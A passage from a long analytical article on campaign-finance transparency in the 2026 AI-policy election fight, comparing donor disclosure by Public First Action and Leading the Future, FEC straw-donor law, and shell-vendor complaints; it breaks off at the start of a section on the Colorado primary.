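None of this bears on whether Public First Action is right about AI. If companies should have to publish how they manage dangerous systems, that is true no matter who pays for the advertisements calling for it. If Anthropic's executives turned out to have supplied the whole $5.5 million, readers would have good reason to look harder at the group's arguments and ask what it had left out, but the arguments would be as sound or unsound as before.

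The charge matters more where people have to rely on the group's word. Outsiders can't check its fundraising totals, and it had not corrected the mistaken coverage of Anthropic's gift. To decide whether the network could defend a vote for AI regulation, a member of Congress needs to know how much election money it has and how likely the donors are to give again. Because the donors are anonymous, the member has only the group's assurances.

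When Anthropic, Public First Action's largest known donor, announced its second $20 million for the group in July, it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to verify AI companies' safety claims. Yet the restriction on Anthropic's own gifts to the group rests on the company's word. Anthropic was plainly thinking of far greater dangers than misdirected donations, but it and Public First Action have fallen well short in their own dealings of the standard it proposes for AI developers.

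Transformer also argued that the secrecy weakens Public First Action's attacks on its opponent, Leading the Future. Transformer said the group regularly accuses Leading the Future of publicly supporting a federal standard for AI while privately fighting regulation of any kind. Transformer wrote that this jab "loses a lot of its punch" while Public First Action keeps its own operations opaque.

This is a fair point about persuasion, since Leading the Future can always reply by asking who funds Public First Action. But the accusation could still be true, because a network can be open about its donors without being honest about its aims, or the reverse.

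In the statement that Transformer quoted as an example, the spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, complained of an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Secrecy does more damage here because the accusation is about money, and anyone who hears it may reasonably wonder who is paying on the other side. The group returned to the theme in June, when its organisers told Axios that a surge in fundraising reflected a growing backlash against the pro-AI super PACs' spending on elections. "Backlash" suggests many angry people, but without a list of donors, nobody outside the group could tell whether the surge came from thousands of people or from a few very rich ones.

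### Transformer's own funders

Transformer has ties to the movement it was criticising. Its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022 and best known for paying the salaries of early-career reporters who cover AI at established news organisations. On the charity funding site Manifund, Tarbell described Transformer as a publication founded within the centre to inform "key decision-makers" about transformative AI.

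Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is a major funder of effective altruist causes. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Tarbell's other backers, including the EA Infrastructure Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Transformer also says it believes there is a real chance that society is close to developing AI that would reshape it and could pose society-wide risks. It says that its funders neither choose nor review stories, and that it will disclose the relationship when it reports on one of them.

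People on the industry's side had been attacking these ties for months before April. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about an article on its legal threats against critical nonprofits. Tarbell was paying the reporter, and one of the nonprofits in the article, the Future of Life Institute, was among Tarbell's funders. NBC added a note disclosing this. Tani thought Tarbell's fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but suggested that editors think twice about taking in journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view.

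Around the same time, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found that safety and regulation were among the subjects they covered most often. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told both outlets that the fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy.

*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an otherwise overheated polemic in The Dossier, makes the sharpest version of the criticism. It argues that a funder does not need to edit anyone's copy if it can choose which reporters and pitches get money. A promise of editorial independence does not answer this argument. The argument also applies more directly to Transformer, which belongs to Tarbell, than to the fellows, who work under editors at Bloomberg or NBC.

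Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, had already used the argument against Transformer. In early 2026, the publication asked him about the money behind several groups he was involved with. He replied that the organisations that funded Transformer, or had employed its staff, were "committed to an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer printed his statement next to a link to its full list of donors, and reported that he had not provided a list of his own. The attacks continued in September, when *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar case, this time presenting Anthropic's allies as the hidden influence.

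### Whether the ties count against this article

Transformer's funding ties to the AI safety movement make its criticism more believable on this subject, because an advocate for the movement would be expected to go easy on the main group spending election money on the movement's behalf. Within about a week in April, Transformer published both the news of Anthropic's restriction and the article on the hidden donors. In July it also reported the group's indirect spending in Colorado. The April article on donors would have deserved more suspicion if it had come from an outlet funded by Leading the Future's donors.

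Transformer has put similar questions to the other side. Its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quoted a text message in which Leamer named OpenAI as a funder of his project. Leading the Future's spokesperson replied that neither the super PACs nor their nonprofits had ever received money from OpenAI.

Some of Transformer's readers even think it is too hard on the AI safety side. One objected to a sentence in another article about money in AI politics, which said that Anthropic had set up a corporate PAC and OpenAI had not. The reader called this technically correct but misleading, because Greg Brockman and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, 10,000 times what any one employee could give to Anthropic's PAC.

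A foundation that shared Public First Action's goals but disliked its tactics might be glad to see it criticised. When the group was getting started, the New York Times named Moskovitz among the people who seemed to be involved, but a representative told Gizmodo that neither he nor his philanthropic organisations were funding it. If that remained true, Transformer's main funder was not funding the group, and the publication had no obvious relationship to disclose. The April article does not mention Transformer's funding. Tarbell has many other backers, however, and readers can't check whether any of them also gave to Public First Action, because the group's donors are secret. Nothing suggests that a funder influenced the article.

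Readers can assess nearly all of the article without trusting Transformer, because the transfers are in public filings and anyone can judge the reasoning. Leamer's reply, like the charge of inconsistency, gives readers a reason to be wary of the speaker but doesn't change the facts.

Tarbell's experience also illustrates the kind of disclosure Transformer was asking for. The Washington Examiner could report that the Future of Life Institute had given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million because Tarbell had published the range. The Dossier took its figure of $7,600 per article from Tarbell's own accounts. Critics used the information to attack the organisation, sometimes unfairly, but readers could use it to judge the attacks. Public First Action's critics and would-be defenders have had much less information to work with.

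### Readers who agreed

The first supporting comment under Transformer's article came from the newsletter One Thousand Means, which wrote "Agreed!" and then criticized Public First Action's strategy. It accused the group of funding conservatives from Donald Trump's MAGA movement, who had no real commitment to AI safety, against moderate Republican challengers. It also thought the group was alienating potential allies on the left by spending in contentious primaries. Naming the donors would not settle these complaints about where the money went, though it might help explain the choices.

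In May a newsletter post, *The Influence Machine*, repeated the $5.5 million figure and the point about irony, which it credited to Transformer. It added no evidence of its own, so it doesn't count as independent support. Nearly all of the post attacks Leading the Future, for paying influencers through its nonprofit arm and for trying to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety law. Its concession that "even the safety-side spending is not straightforward" is still interesting, because the post clearly favours enforceable AI rules.

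In a Bloomberg article that month about a complaint against two of Leading the Future's super PACs, Birnbaum (2026) noted that Public First had also faced criticism for limited donor disclosure.

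## The case for leaving the donors unnamed

Public First Action gave no reason for keeping its donors anonymous when Transformer raised the matter in April. Its general policy was not to discuss them, and its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, talked about the other side's money instead. Most of the case for anonymity therefore has to come from outside the group.

The closest thing to a reply came from Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who had given $500,000 to Public First PAC under his own name. Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) to keep some donors out of sight "seems pretty standard." So at least the largest named donor didn't share the wish for openness that Transformer had expected. When Transformer asked why the money had gone to the PAC and not the nonprofit, Cohen talked about wanting to counteract the AI industry's political spending, particularly Leading the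 Future's. That has little to do with privacy, but it fits the practical advantage of giving directly to a super PAC, which can spend the whole gift on elections.

The group's two leaders have also talked about its money without defending the secrecy. While planning the network, Carson told the Washington Examiner that he and Stewart had spoken to donors "both in-and-out of industry" about countering their opponents' "unmatched election spending". In a June fundraising release quoted by Axios, Carson said that no official who backed AI safeguards would "stand alone". In July, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had given to the group.

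### How common the route is

Cohen was right that many groups fund super PACs through nonprofits. Shaw gives the practice's usual nickname, "gray money", and notes that the nonprofit typically shares leaders and staff with the super PAC, much as in Carson and Stewart's network.

Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, tracks the four main super PACs that fight for control of Congress. In Issue One's *Four main super PACs focused on control of Congress* (2026), their total for January 2025 to March 2026 was $492 million, of which $119 million, about 24 percent, came from affiliated nonprofits. Three months later the share had reached 28 percent. The breakdown comes from Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026):

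| Super PAC | Affiliated nonprofit | From the nonprofit, January 2025 to June 2026 | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund (Republican) | One Nation | $70.7 million | 28% |
| Senate Majority PAC (Democratic) | Majority Forward | $61.0 million | 35% |
| Congressional Leadership Fund (Republican) | American Action Network | $44.2 million | 27% |
| House Majority PAC (Democratic) | House Majority Forward | $21.7 million | 18% |
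| All four | | $197.7 million | 28% |

In the 2023–2024 election cycle, each of the four got about a fifth of its money this way, so the practice is growing. The two parties rely on it about equally. The two Republican committees raised 58 percent of both the total and the nonprofit money.

The Public First network relies on nonprofit money far more heavily than the parties do. Its nonprofit supplied two thirds of what Public First PAC raised in the first quarter, and roughly nine tenths of what Defending Our Values PAC received in the year to 3 June. Taking some money this way is standard, but none of the four big party committees got more than 35 percent of its money from a nonprofit.

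The fact that a practice is common is weak evidence that people should follow it. Issue One published its figures as a complaint about the practice, and rivals for the same seats may all dislike it but continue because nobody wants to stop first.

Custom does support a narrower defence, though neither Cohen nor the group made it. People who gave to a 501(c)(4) in early 2026 did so on the usual terms, which include privacy. If the group published their names now, it would break an understanding that some of them may have relied on. That is a good reason not to name past donors without asking them, but it doesn't justify failing to ask, and it doesn't apply to future gifts.

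### When passing money on becomes illegal

Funding a super PAC through a nonprofit is standard, but it can still be illegal in a particular case. Federal law forbids anyone to make a contribution in the name of another person, which includes companies and nonprofits, to knowingly let their own name be used for one, or to knowingly accept one. In the simplest violation, A gives money to B, a straw donor, who gives it to a committee that reports B as the source. This looks the same on paper as a nonprofit legally funding a super PAC, and the difference is who decided that the money should go there.

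An FEC case from Georgia, MUR 8110 (for "matter under review"), turned on that question. Two voters, Shklovsky and Lewicki (2023), in *Amended Complaint*, alleged that somebody had used three new nonprofits to hide money meant for the state's 2020 Senate elections:

1. An unknown donor gave $5 million to the American Coalition for Conservative Policies.
2. The coalition sent $3.1 million to a second nonprofit, Policies, Solutions, and Action for America (PSAA), and $1.8 million to a third, RightOn Issues.
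3. PSAA gave $1.475 million to a super PAC and $1.5 million to RightOn Issues.
4. RightOn Issues gave $1.32 million to three super PACs, including the one that PSAA had funded.

The super PACs ended up with $2.795 million. The voters argued that the extra steps had a purpose. PSAA gave 47.6 percent of its money to a super PAC. Sending the other $1.5 million there too would have raised that share to well over half, and the FEC might have treated PSAA as a political committee that had to name its donors.

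The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation. Their *First General Counsel's Report* describes six warning signs that a group may be a mere conduit. The table applies them to PSAA and, for comparison, to Public First Action through February 2026.

| Warning sign | PSAA in 2020 | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| It gives soon after it forms | About ten weeks | First gift within weeks of its launch, large ones about two months later |
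| It gives soon after money arrives | Three days at most | Unknown, because the dates of most donations are not public |
| It did little beforehand | No activity found | A new group, so little track record |
| The gift is large beside its other spending | Almost its only expense | Unknown until it files its tax return |
| It passes on most of what it received | About 96 percent, to a super PAC and RightOn Issues | About 11 percent, if it had raised nearly $50 million as Carson said |
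| It has no online presence | None found | A website with a policy agenda |

Public First Action looks like a young organisation with a programme of its own, whereas PSAA looks like a shell. Public First Action also passed on an especially low share of its money. In an earlier case, the FEC found a violation after the American Conservative Union, a nonprofit, received $1.8 million and gave 95 percent of it to a super PAC the same day.

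A low share is not a complete defence, though. The lawyers also cited FEC cases against people who passed on only half or a third of what they received. A genuine organisation with a large budget can still act as a conduit for one gift if the donor told it where to send the money.

The FEC closed the Georgia case without deciding whether the transfers were legal. According to its *MUR #8110*, the six commissioners split 3–3 on whether there was reason to believe that anyone had broken the law, split 3–3 again on dismissing the complaint, and then voted 6–0 to close the file. An investigation needs four votes, so the first tie prevented one.

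An FEC lawyer told one of the super PACs the result (Rabinowitz, 2024), and the three commissioners who had voted to dismiss published their reasons. They wanted evidence that the intermediaries had given "at the direction of another", and they found none. Nobody could show whether the coalition's $1.8 million reached RightOn Issues before or after RightOn Issues paid the super PACs. RightOn Issues had also raised more than $2 million from unrelated donors, which suggested to the three commissioners that it was not just passing on somebody else's money.

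The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued on the voters' behalf. It argues that the three commissioners read the ban so narrowly that it doesn't cover the common schemes. The FEC (2026) answered in court that the commissioners had not limited the ban to conduits who pass money on immediately. On 30 September 2026 the judge let a disputed part of CREW's suit continue, but had not yet decided whether the dismissal was lawful.

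Applied to Public First Action, the law turns on conversations that outsiders can't hear. If a donor told the nonprofit to send $1.5 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the FEC could treat that donor as the true contributor. If the donor gave to the group in general and its leaders chose where the money went, the group is the contributor and the public filings are correct. Carson's remark about discussing "election spending" with donors suggests that some of them knew what their money might do, but knowing is not directing. The two transfers of $1.5 million in February, one to each partisan committee, look more like a group dividing its own budget than like donors' instructions. (A donor who wanted to help both parties could have asked for the same split.)

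Nobody appears to have accused Public First Action of breaking this law. Craig Holman of Public Citizen warned about earmarked gifts, but he was describing what a federal contractor might do, not what the group had done. Even Transformer, which has criticised the group, wrote in its article on the Colorado race that obscuring funding this way "is not illegal". The FEC keeps open complaints confidential, but the people who file them often publicise them, as happened with a different group in November. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a nonprofit that supplied at least $26 million to a cluster of Democratic super PACs. The nonprofit had formed only weeks earlier, and a watchdog filed a federal complaint.

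The FEC's silence on Public First Action means very little, because the agency lost its quorum on 1 May 2025. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reported a year later that the commission still could not investigate suspected violations or issue fines. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, released a week after Transformer's article, Broussard (2026) was still asking the Senate to act on nominees.

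### A richer opponent

Carson's complaint about "unmatched" spending suggests a better argument for anonymity than custom. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, when Public First Action was only starting up. If Public First Action names its donors and some stop giving, Leading the Future's advantage grows.

A supporter's newsletter post from around the launch helps explain the reasoning, although it was not about anonymity. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth wrote that the advertisements needn't mention AI at all, because their purpose is to teach politicians whether siding with the industry will help or hurt them politically. A second network gives politicians who favour regulation another source of support. The post also argued that political money has diminishing returns, because the first advertisements make a candidate known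 and later ones have the harder job of changing minds. An extra dollar therefore helps the side with less money more.

A lost dollar therefore also hurts the smaller side more. Suppose the donors would have withheld a fifth of the $5.55 million if they had expected to be named publicly. The super PACs would have had about $1.1 million less for the early primaries, while Leading the Future would have lost nothing.

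The whole argument depends on the fifth point, which is an assumption. Neither Public First Action nor any donor has said publicly that donors would have withheld money if they had to be named. Leading the Future's main super PAC names its donors and still raised far more, so disclosure doesn't deter big political donors in general. The argument works only if Public First Action's donors have more to lose from being named than a venture capital firm does.

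The imbalance also shrank. It was severe in April, when the three Public First super PACs had less than $3 million combined. By the end of June, CNBC found, Leading the Future had spent a little over $24 million on races and Public First $20 million. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one, the New York primary in which it supported Alex Bores. Leading the Future still had more in reserve, with $31.5 million in its main super PAC after sending $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But Public First could now nearly match its opponent's spending, which weakened this argument for leaving its donors unnamed.

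A less flattering reason for a campaign group to like anonymity is that opponents can't make an issue of donors they can't identify. danieleth noticed that Bores was campaigning on Leading the Future's opposition to him, and thought the group's money was becoming "a little toxic". Anonymity gives Public First Action an advantage, but only because some voters care who is paying.

### Fear of reprisals

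People who could lose a job or face threats over a donation have the best claim to privacy, and the Supreme Court has protected such people since the civil rights era. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), Alabama demanded the names and addresses of the NAACP's members in the state. The NAACP refused and showed that members identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The justices unanimously took its side, reasoning that forcing a group to reveal its members can stop people from joining it.

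*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended the protection to donors who had not shown that they were in danger. California required charities to give the state a confidential list of their largest donors, which the state said would help it police fraud. The Court struck the rule down for all charities, six to three. The majority held that a disclosure rule must be "narrowly tailored" to its purpose, and found that California collected sensitive names from every charity but hardly used them to start investigations.

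Elections are different because voters have a use for the donors' names. In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for political advertising. They allowed exceptions for groups that show a reasonable probability that their donors would face threats, harassment or reprisals, which Citizens United had not shown. Michael Beckel of Issue One argues that the majority assumed citizens could see who was funding the advertisements, and that dark money has made that assumption false. Calcagno thinks Congress could constitutionally make groups like Public First Action name their donors, but the argument depends partly on the Court adopting a broader idea of corruption. So the donors can stay anonymous mainly because Congress has not required disclosure, and how far it could go is unsettled.

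These cases limit what a government may demand, and no government has demanded Public First Action's list. They don't stop a group from publishing names with its donors' consent. But the concern behind the rulings, that some people will stop supporting a cause if support exposes them, applies here too.

The concern is most believable for the AI company employees Carson mentioned. An OpenAI employee who gives to Public First Action is helping to fight a network that the company's president funds. An executive whose firm sells to the government might worry instead about how Washington would react, since the group opposes Republican efforts in Congress to override state AI laws. Both fears are plausible, but the group has not publicly given either as its reason for leaving donors unnamed, and no donor has come forward with an example.

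Some AI company employees have donated openly. Mission Local reported that Kate Woolverton, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $250,000 to Public First, and it quoted an OpenAI statement that employees are free to donate in their personal capacities. This suggests that not every AI worker needs anonymity. But people who give under their own names are the ones who felt able to, so their donations don't show how many others held back. Even if a company allows employees to donate, a manager could still resent them for it.

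This kind of fear justifies protecting the people who have it. The Brennan Center (2026) notes that even the Disclose Act, a bill meant to end dark money, would exempt donors who face serious threats or reprisals. The same protection is much harder to justify for a wealthy investor. danieleth expected the group's donors to include early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI. These investors have no boss to fear over this, and voters might particularly want to know about their holdings.

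Public First Action could tell voters a good deal and still protect a nervous engineer. It could publish the number of donors behind the super PAC money, the size of the largest gift and the share from people with a stake in AI companies, which would identify almost nobody. Carson has already told a reporter where some of the donors work.

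## Whether Leading the Future is more open about its money

In April, Transformer contrasted Public First Action with its main opponent, Leading the Future, which it said "fully discloses all of its donors" and hides none of its funding behind a dark money group. That was accurate for Leading the Future's super PACs at the time. But the network also has a nonprofit that keeps its donors private, and two of the super PACs pay nearly all their money to two companies with no websites and no known clients outside the network.

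### Who gives

Leading the Future's central super PAC had raised $75.54 million by 31 March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Its partisan affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, get most of their money through transfers from it, but each has also had an outside donor. The table combines the tracker's data with Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and a complaint that Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed with the FEC in May.

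| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | September 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | September 2025 |
| Perplex AI | Leading the Future | $100,000 | 2025 |
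| Ron Conway, a venture capitalist | Think Big | $500,000 | October 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 | 2025 |
| Total | | $75.85 million | |

Some published totals are much larger. Campaign Legal Center wrote that a few investors had put in over $125 million, and *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gave the same figure the day before the election. Both seem to have counted $50 million twice. Campaign Legal Center lists $50 million from the firm Andreessen Horowitz as well as $25 million from each founder, but the super PAC's receipts are too small to include both. Axios reported that the super PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter from the firm and its founders together, and the two founders' February gifts add up to that amount.

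It's less clear whether to call the $50 million the founders' money or the firm's. Transformer's tracker lists the two founders, while Public Citizen counts $50.1 million in corporate money to Leading the Future, which matches the $50 million plus Perplex AI's gift. Either way, a voter can see who is behind the money.

Transformer noted a similar ambiguity about the Brockmans, who say they give in a "personal capacity". This lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms while its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors on the industry's side. The filings list OpenAI as his employer.

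Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff, and that a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted giving at all. Leading the Future took in no new donations between July and September. This supports one argument for leaving Public First Action's donors unnamed, which is that exposure can cost a campaign money. It also shows why people want the names, since employees can't object to a donation they don't know about.

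The smallest gift to the central super PAC, $100,000, raises the hardest legal question. Transformer wrote that the money came from Perplexity, which the contractor ban covers, through a "technically separate entity", Perplex AI. The filing lists Perplex AI, but Leading the Future named Perplexity when describing its own donors, according to NOTUS. The gift may be legal if Perplex AI is a separate business with its own money and no government contracts, but the filing doesn't show whether it is.

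### What the network claims to have raised

Leading the Future has announced much more money than its FEC reports contain. It said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and started the new year with $70 million in cash, NOTUS reported. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash in the filings of the super PAC and its affiliated groups. (The announced $125 million is a different figure from the mistaken $125 million above, although the coincidence may have made the mistake harder to spot.)

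The gap was therefore about $74 million in fundraising and $20 million in cash. Some of the $74 million had probably been pledged but not yet paid. The super PAC raised another $25 million in early 2026, which would have brought the total to $150 million, but in April the network claimed only "more than $140 million". That makes sense if the earlier total already included unpaid pledges. The rest of the $74 million presumably went to the nonprofit side, where no public filing names the donors.

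### Build American AI

The nonprofit side is mainly Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) like Public First Action. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it at its launch as an offshoot of Leading the Future that would run ads about legislation while the super PAC worked on elections. Its director, Nathan Leamer, oversaw a $10 million ad campaign for a federal law overriding state AI rules. He did not give Transformer a list of the group's donors.

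Transformer acknowledged in April that Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, almost certainly had undisclosed donors, but thought this mattered less because the nonprofit was not the network's main tool for influencing elections. The two networks also move money in opposite directions. If a donor gives $1 million to Leading the Future, which passes it to Build American AI, the super PAC has to report both the gift and the transfer. The public then knows where the money came from, even if it learns little about what the nonprofit did with it. Public First Action's money moves from nonprofit to super PAC, and only that route puts anonymous money into elections.

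That distinction helps Leading the Future only if the nonprofit's money came from the super PAC, and most of it did not. On 31 August, Build American AI told Axios that it had $50 million in the bank, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026). Koltai found that the super PAC had paid out about $52 million, of which $40 million went to Think Big and American Mission. Another $3 million went to a state committee in Florida. That left at most $9 million for everything else, including the super PAC's running costs, so at least $41 million of the nonprofit's balance came from elsewhere.

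Build American AI's donors may be the same people who fund the super PAC, and may also include companies that don't want their involvement known. Leading the Future denies that OpenAI is one of them, but outsiders can't check this because the donor list is private. Public First Action's network is similarly hard to check, except that its largest known donor, Anthropic, announced its own gifts.

### A super PAC with no reported donors

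Transformer wrote in April that Public First Action was "so far" the only one of the AI nonprofits it named that had sent money to super PACs. Four months later, Build American AI announced its own super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the campaign would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and that the group was focusing for now on issues rather than particular races.

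By late October it had moved on to particular races. Tony's Kansas City's *Data Center PAC Spends EPIC Cash In Kansas Elections* (2026) quoted an NBC News report that Building the Future was spending more than $1.5 million to help Ty Masterson, the Republican candidate for governor of Kansas. The group also spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Graham's defeat was the AI super PACs' costliest of the general election.

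On 1 December the tracker still showed no donors to Building the Future, because the committee's latest listed report ended on 30 September, by which time it had raised nothing. As Hashim and Irwin pointed out, it must have raised some money after that date. Citation Needed writes that all the network's committees get their money from the same core backers, which is plausible, but a report showing no receipts can't confirm it.

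If the money came directly from Andreessen or Horowitz, Transformer's comparison holds. If it came from Build American AI, Leading the Future has adopted the practice that Transformer criticised, though on a smaller scale. Build American AI is an obvious candidate because it started the super PAC and has $50 million.

### Innovation Council Action

Transformer also mentioned a third group, Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports the Trump administration's AI policies. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it. It appeared in late March 2026 with a claimed $100 million and an endorsement from David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI. Observers expected it to create a super PAC.

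When Transformer looked for the group's spending almost three months later, it found none in federal or state records. A video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views. On 29 April an officer of the nonprofit had filed to dissolve it, then reversed the filing 11 minutes later. The next day he closed a PAC that had listed the same website. A spokesperson said that earlier reporting on the group's "spending and structure remains accurate" and that its plans had never involved that PAC.

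Innovation Council Action is the least transparent of the three groups, since outsiders can't confirm that the $100 million exists. But as of June it didn't appear to have put anonymous money into an election, the practice Transformer objected to. Budowich's record suggests that it could do so. Issue One found that Securing American Greatness, an earlier nonprofit of his, put more than $67 million into pro-Trump super PACs before the 2024 election. One of that nonprofit's few known donors is the chipmaker Qualcomm, which voluntarily disclosed a $1 million gift.

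### Who gets paid

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who funds them, and Leading the Future looks much worse on payments. Federal law requires a committee to give the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint on 5 May that Think Big and American Mission got around this rule by sending nearly all their payments through two shell companies.

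| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending in the complaint | $6.7 million | $4.4 million |
| Main company paid | Lantern Production Consultants | Summit Ridge Media Group |
| Company's share of spending | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Company formed | 30 October 2025, Delaware | 30 October 2025, Delaware |
| Company's address | Mail centre in Sparks, Nevada | Mail centre in Reno, Nevada |
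| Other known clients | None | American Mission Florida, a state committee in the same network |

The super PACs reported paying these companies for an unusual range of work, including television advertising, text messages and consulting. Think Big also reported paying its company for polling and direct mail. Campaign Legal Center argues that a firm only weeks old is unlikely to have done all of this itself, so other businesses, which the filings don't name, must have done the work and received most of the money.

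Using subcontractors is not itself a violation. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said that a committee need not list the businesses its media firm hires. It gave three main reasons:

1. The firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it.
2. The two sides negotiated their contract at arm's length, as independent businesses would.
3. The firm expected to have other clients.

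In later cases the FEC required committees to name the final recipient when the intermediary was not really independent or only passed the money along. In one case, Senate candidate Woody Jenkins had paid a phone-bank business through his media firm to keep the business's name out of his reports, because it had ties to the white supremacist David Duke.

The evidence against the two Delaware companies is circumstantial but fairly strong. Two super PACs that work with opposing parties are unlikely to have hired unrelated firms that formed in the same state on the same day. The payments also covered banking and payment-processing fees, which suggests the companies were handling the super PACs' accounts as well as selling them services. But Campaign Legal Center concedes that the public record doesn't show whether either company has officers or employees. If they have staff who plan the campaigns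 and choose the subcontractors, Leading the Future has a better defence.

A recent precedent also supports it. The FEC dismissed a complaint alleging that Donald Trump's 2020 campaign had sent more than $750 million through a company that campaign officials apparently controlled. Three commissioners voted to dismiss, partly because they thought a committee must name the final recipient only when the company in between is "merely a conduit". Campaign Legal Center considers that reading of the law wrong and sued the FEC over the dismissal (Campaign Legal Center, 2022). The litigation was still going on when the group filed the new complaint.

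The sums have grown since May. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), Sledge reported in October that more than $30 million had gone through the two companies. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million. Leading the Future didn't answer Sledge's request for comment, though it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. In late October the FEC still lacked the quorum it needs to act on the complaint. News From The States reported that a similar complaint against another super PAC, Lead Left, was unlikely to get a quick response for the same reason.

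For most voters, the names of pollsters and advertising firms are less important than the names of donors. But Campaign Legal Center's main argument for disclosing the firms is that voters need to know where campaign money goes in order to cast informed ballots. It adds that the names help enforce the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates. If a super PAC and a candidate hire the same consultant, the consultant can carry plans from one to the other, and nobody can check for this if the super PAC's filings name only a shell company. Payments can also show whether a network's leaders are profiting from it. Zac Moffatt, who helps run Leading the Future, co-founded the consultancy Targeted Victory. Transformer found that another nonprofit, set up by a Targeted Victory executive, paid the firm more than 75 percent of its total spending in 2022 and 2023. No filing shows that Lantern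 or Summit Ridge paid Targeted Victory, but the filings don't list their subcontractors.

None of this makes up for what Public First Action does not disclose. Someone who sees an advertisement from Think Big can find Leading the Future among its donors, then look up Leading the Future and find Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. That is useful because the connection is hard to see from the advertisements themselves. Koltai found a Think Big advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission advertisement calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", both paid for from the same source. Public First's committees also tailored their advertisements to each party's voters, but voters can usually trace the money behind them only as far as the nonprofit.

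Transformer was therefore right about the most important part of the comparison, who funds the super PACs, but its praise should specify the date it applies to.

| | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Donors to the super PACs | Seven named donors gave $75.85 million (31 March 2026) | Direct donors are named, but $24.3 million came from the nonprofit (2 November 2026) |
| Donors to the nonprofit | Build American AI names none and said it had $50 million in the bank (31 August 2026) | Public First Action names none, but Anthropic has announced gifts of $40 million (July 2026) |
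| Super PAC money with no original donor on record | Building the Future spent $2.51 million on a Senate race before reporting any donors (1 December 2026) | All the money from the nonprofit, plus $2 million it sent to an outside super PAC, Latino Victory Fund (July 2026) |
| Companies paid | Two affiliates report paying nearly everything to two Delaware companies, and a complaint is pending (late October 2026) | The complaint does not concern this network (May 2026) |
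| Announced fundraising | More than $140 million, of which filings show about $76 million (April 2026) | More than $80 million, with no public filing to check it against (30 June 2026) |

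## What voters could find out before they voted

Transformer's criticism rests on harm to voters, and several 2026 races show that harm. A voter who sees a political advertisement may want to know who paid for it, where that group got the money, and what the people behind it want from the winner. The spender's name appears on the advertisement, and usually on the FEC's website within two days. The original source of the money may appear weeks later, or never. Nobody has to state a motive, so voters must infer it from whatever names they have.

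### The Colorado primary

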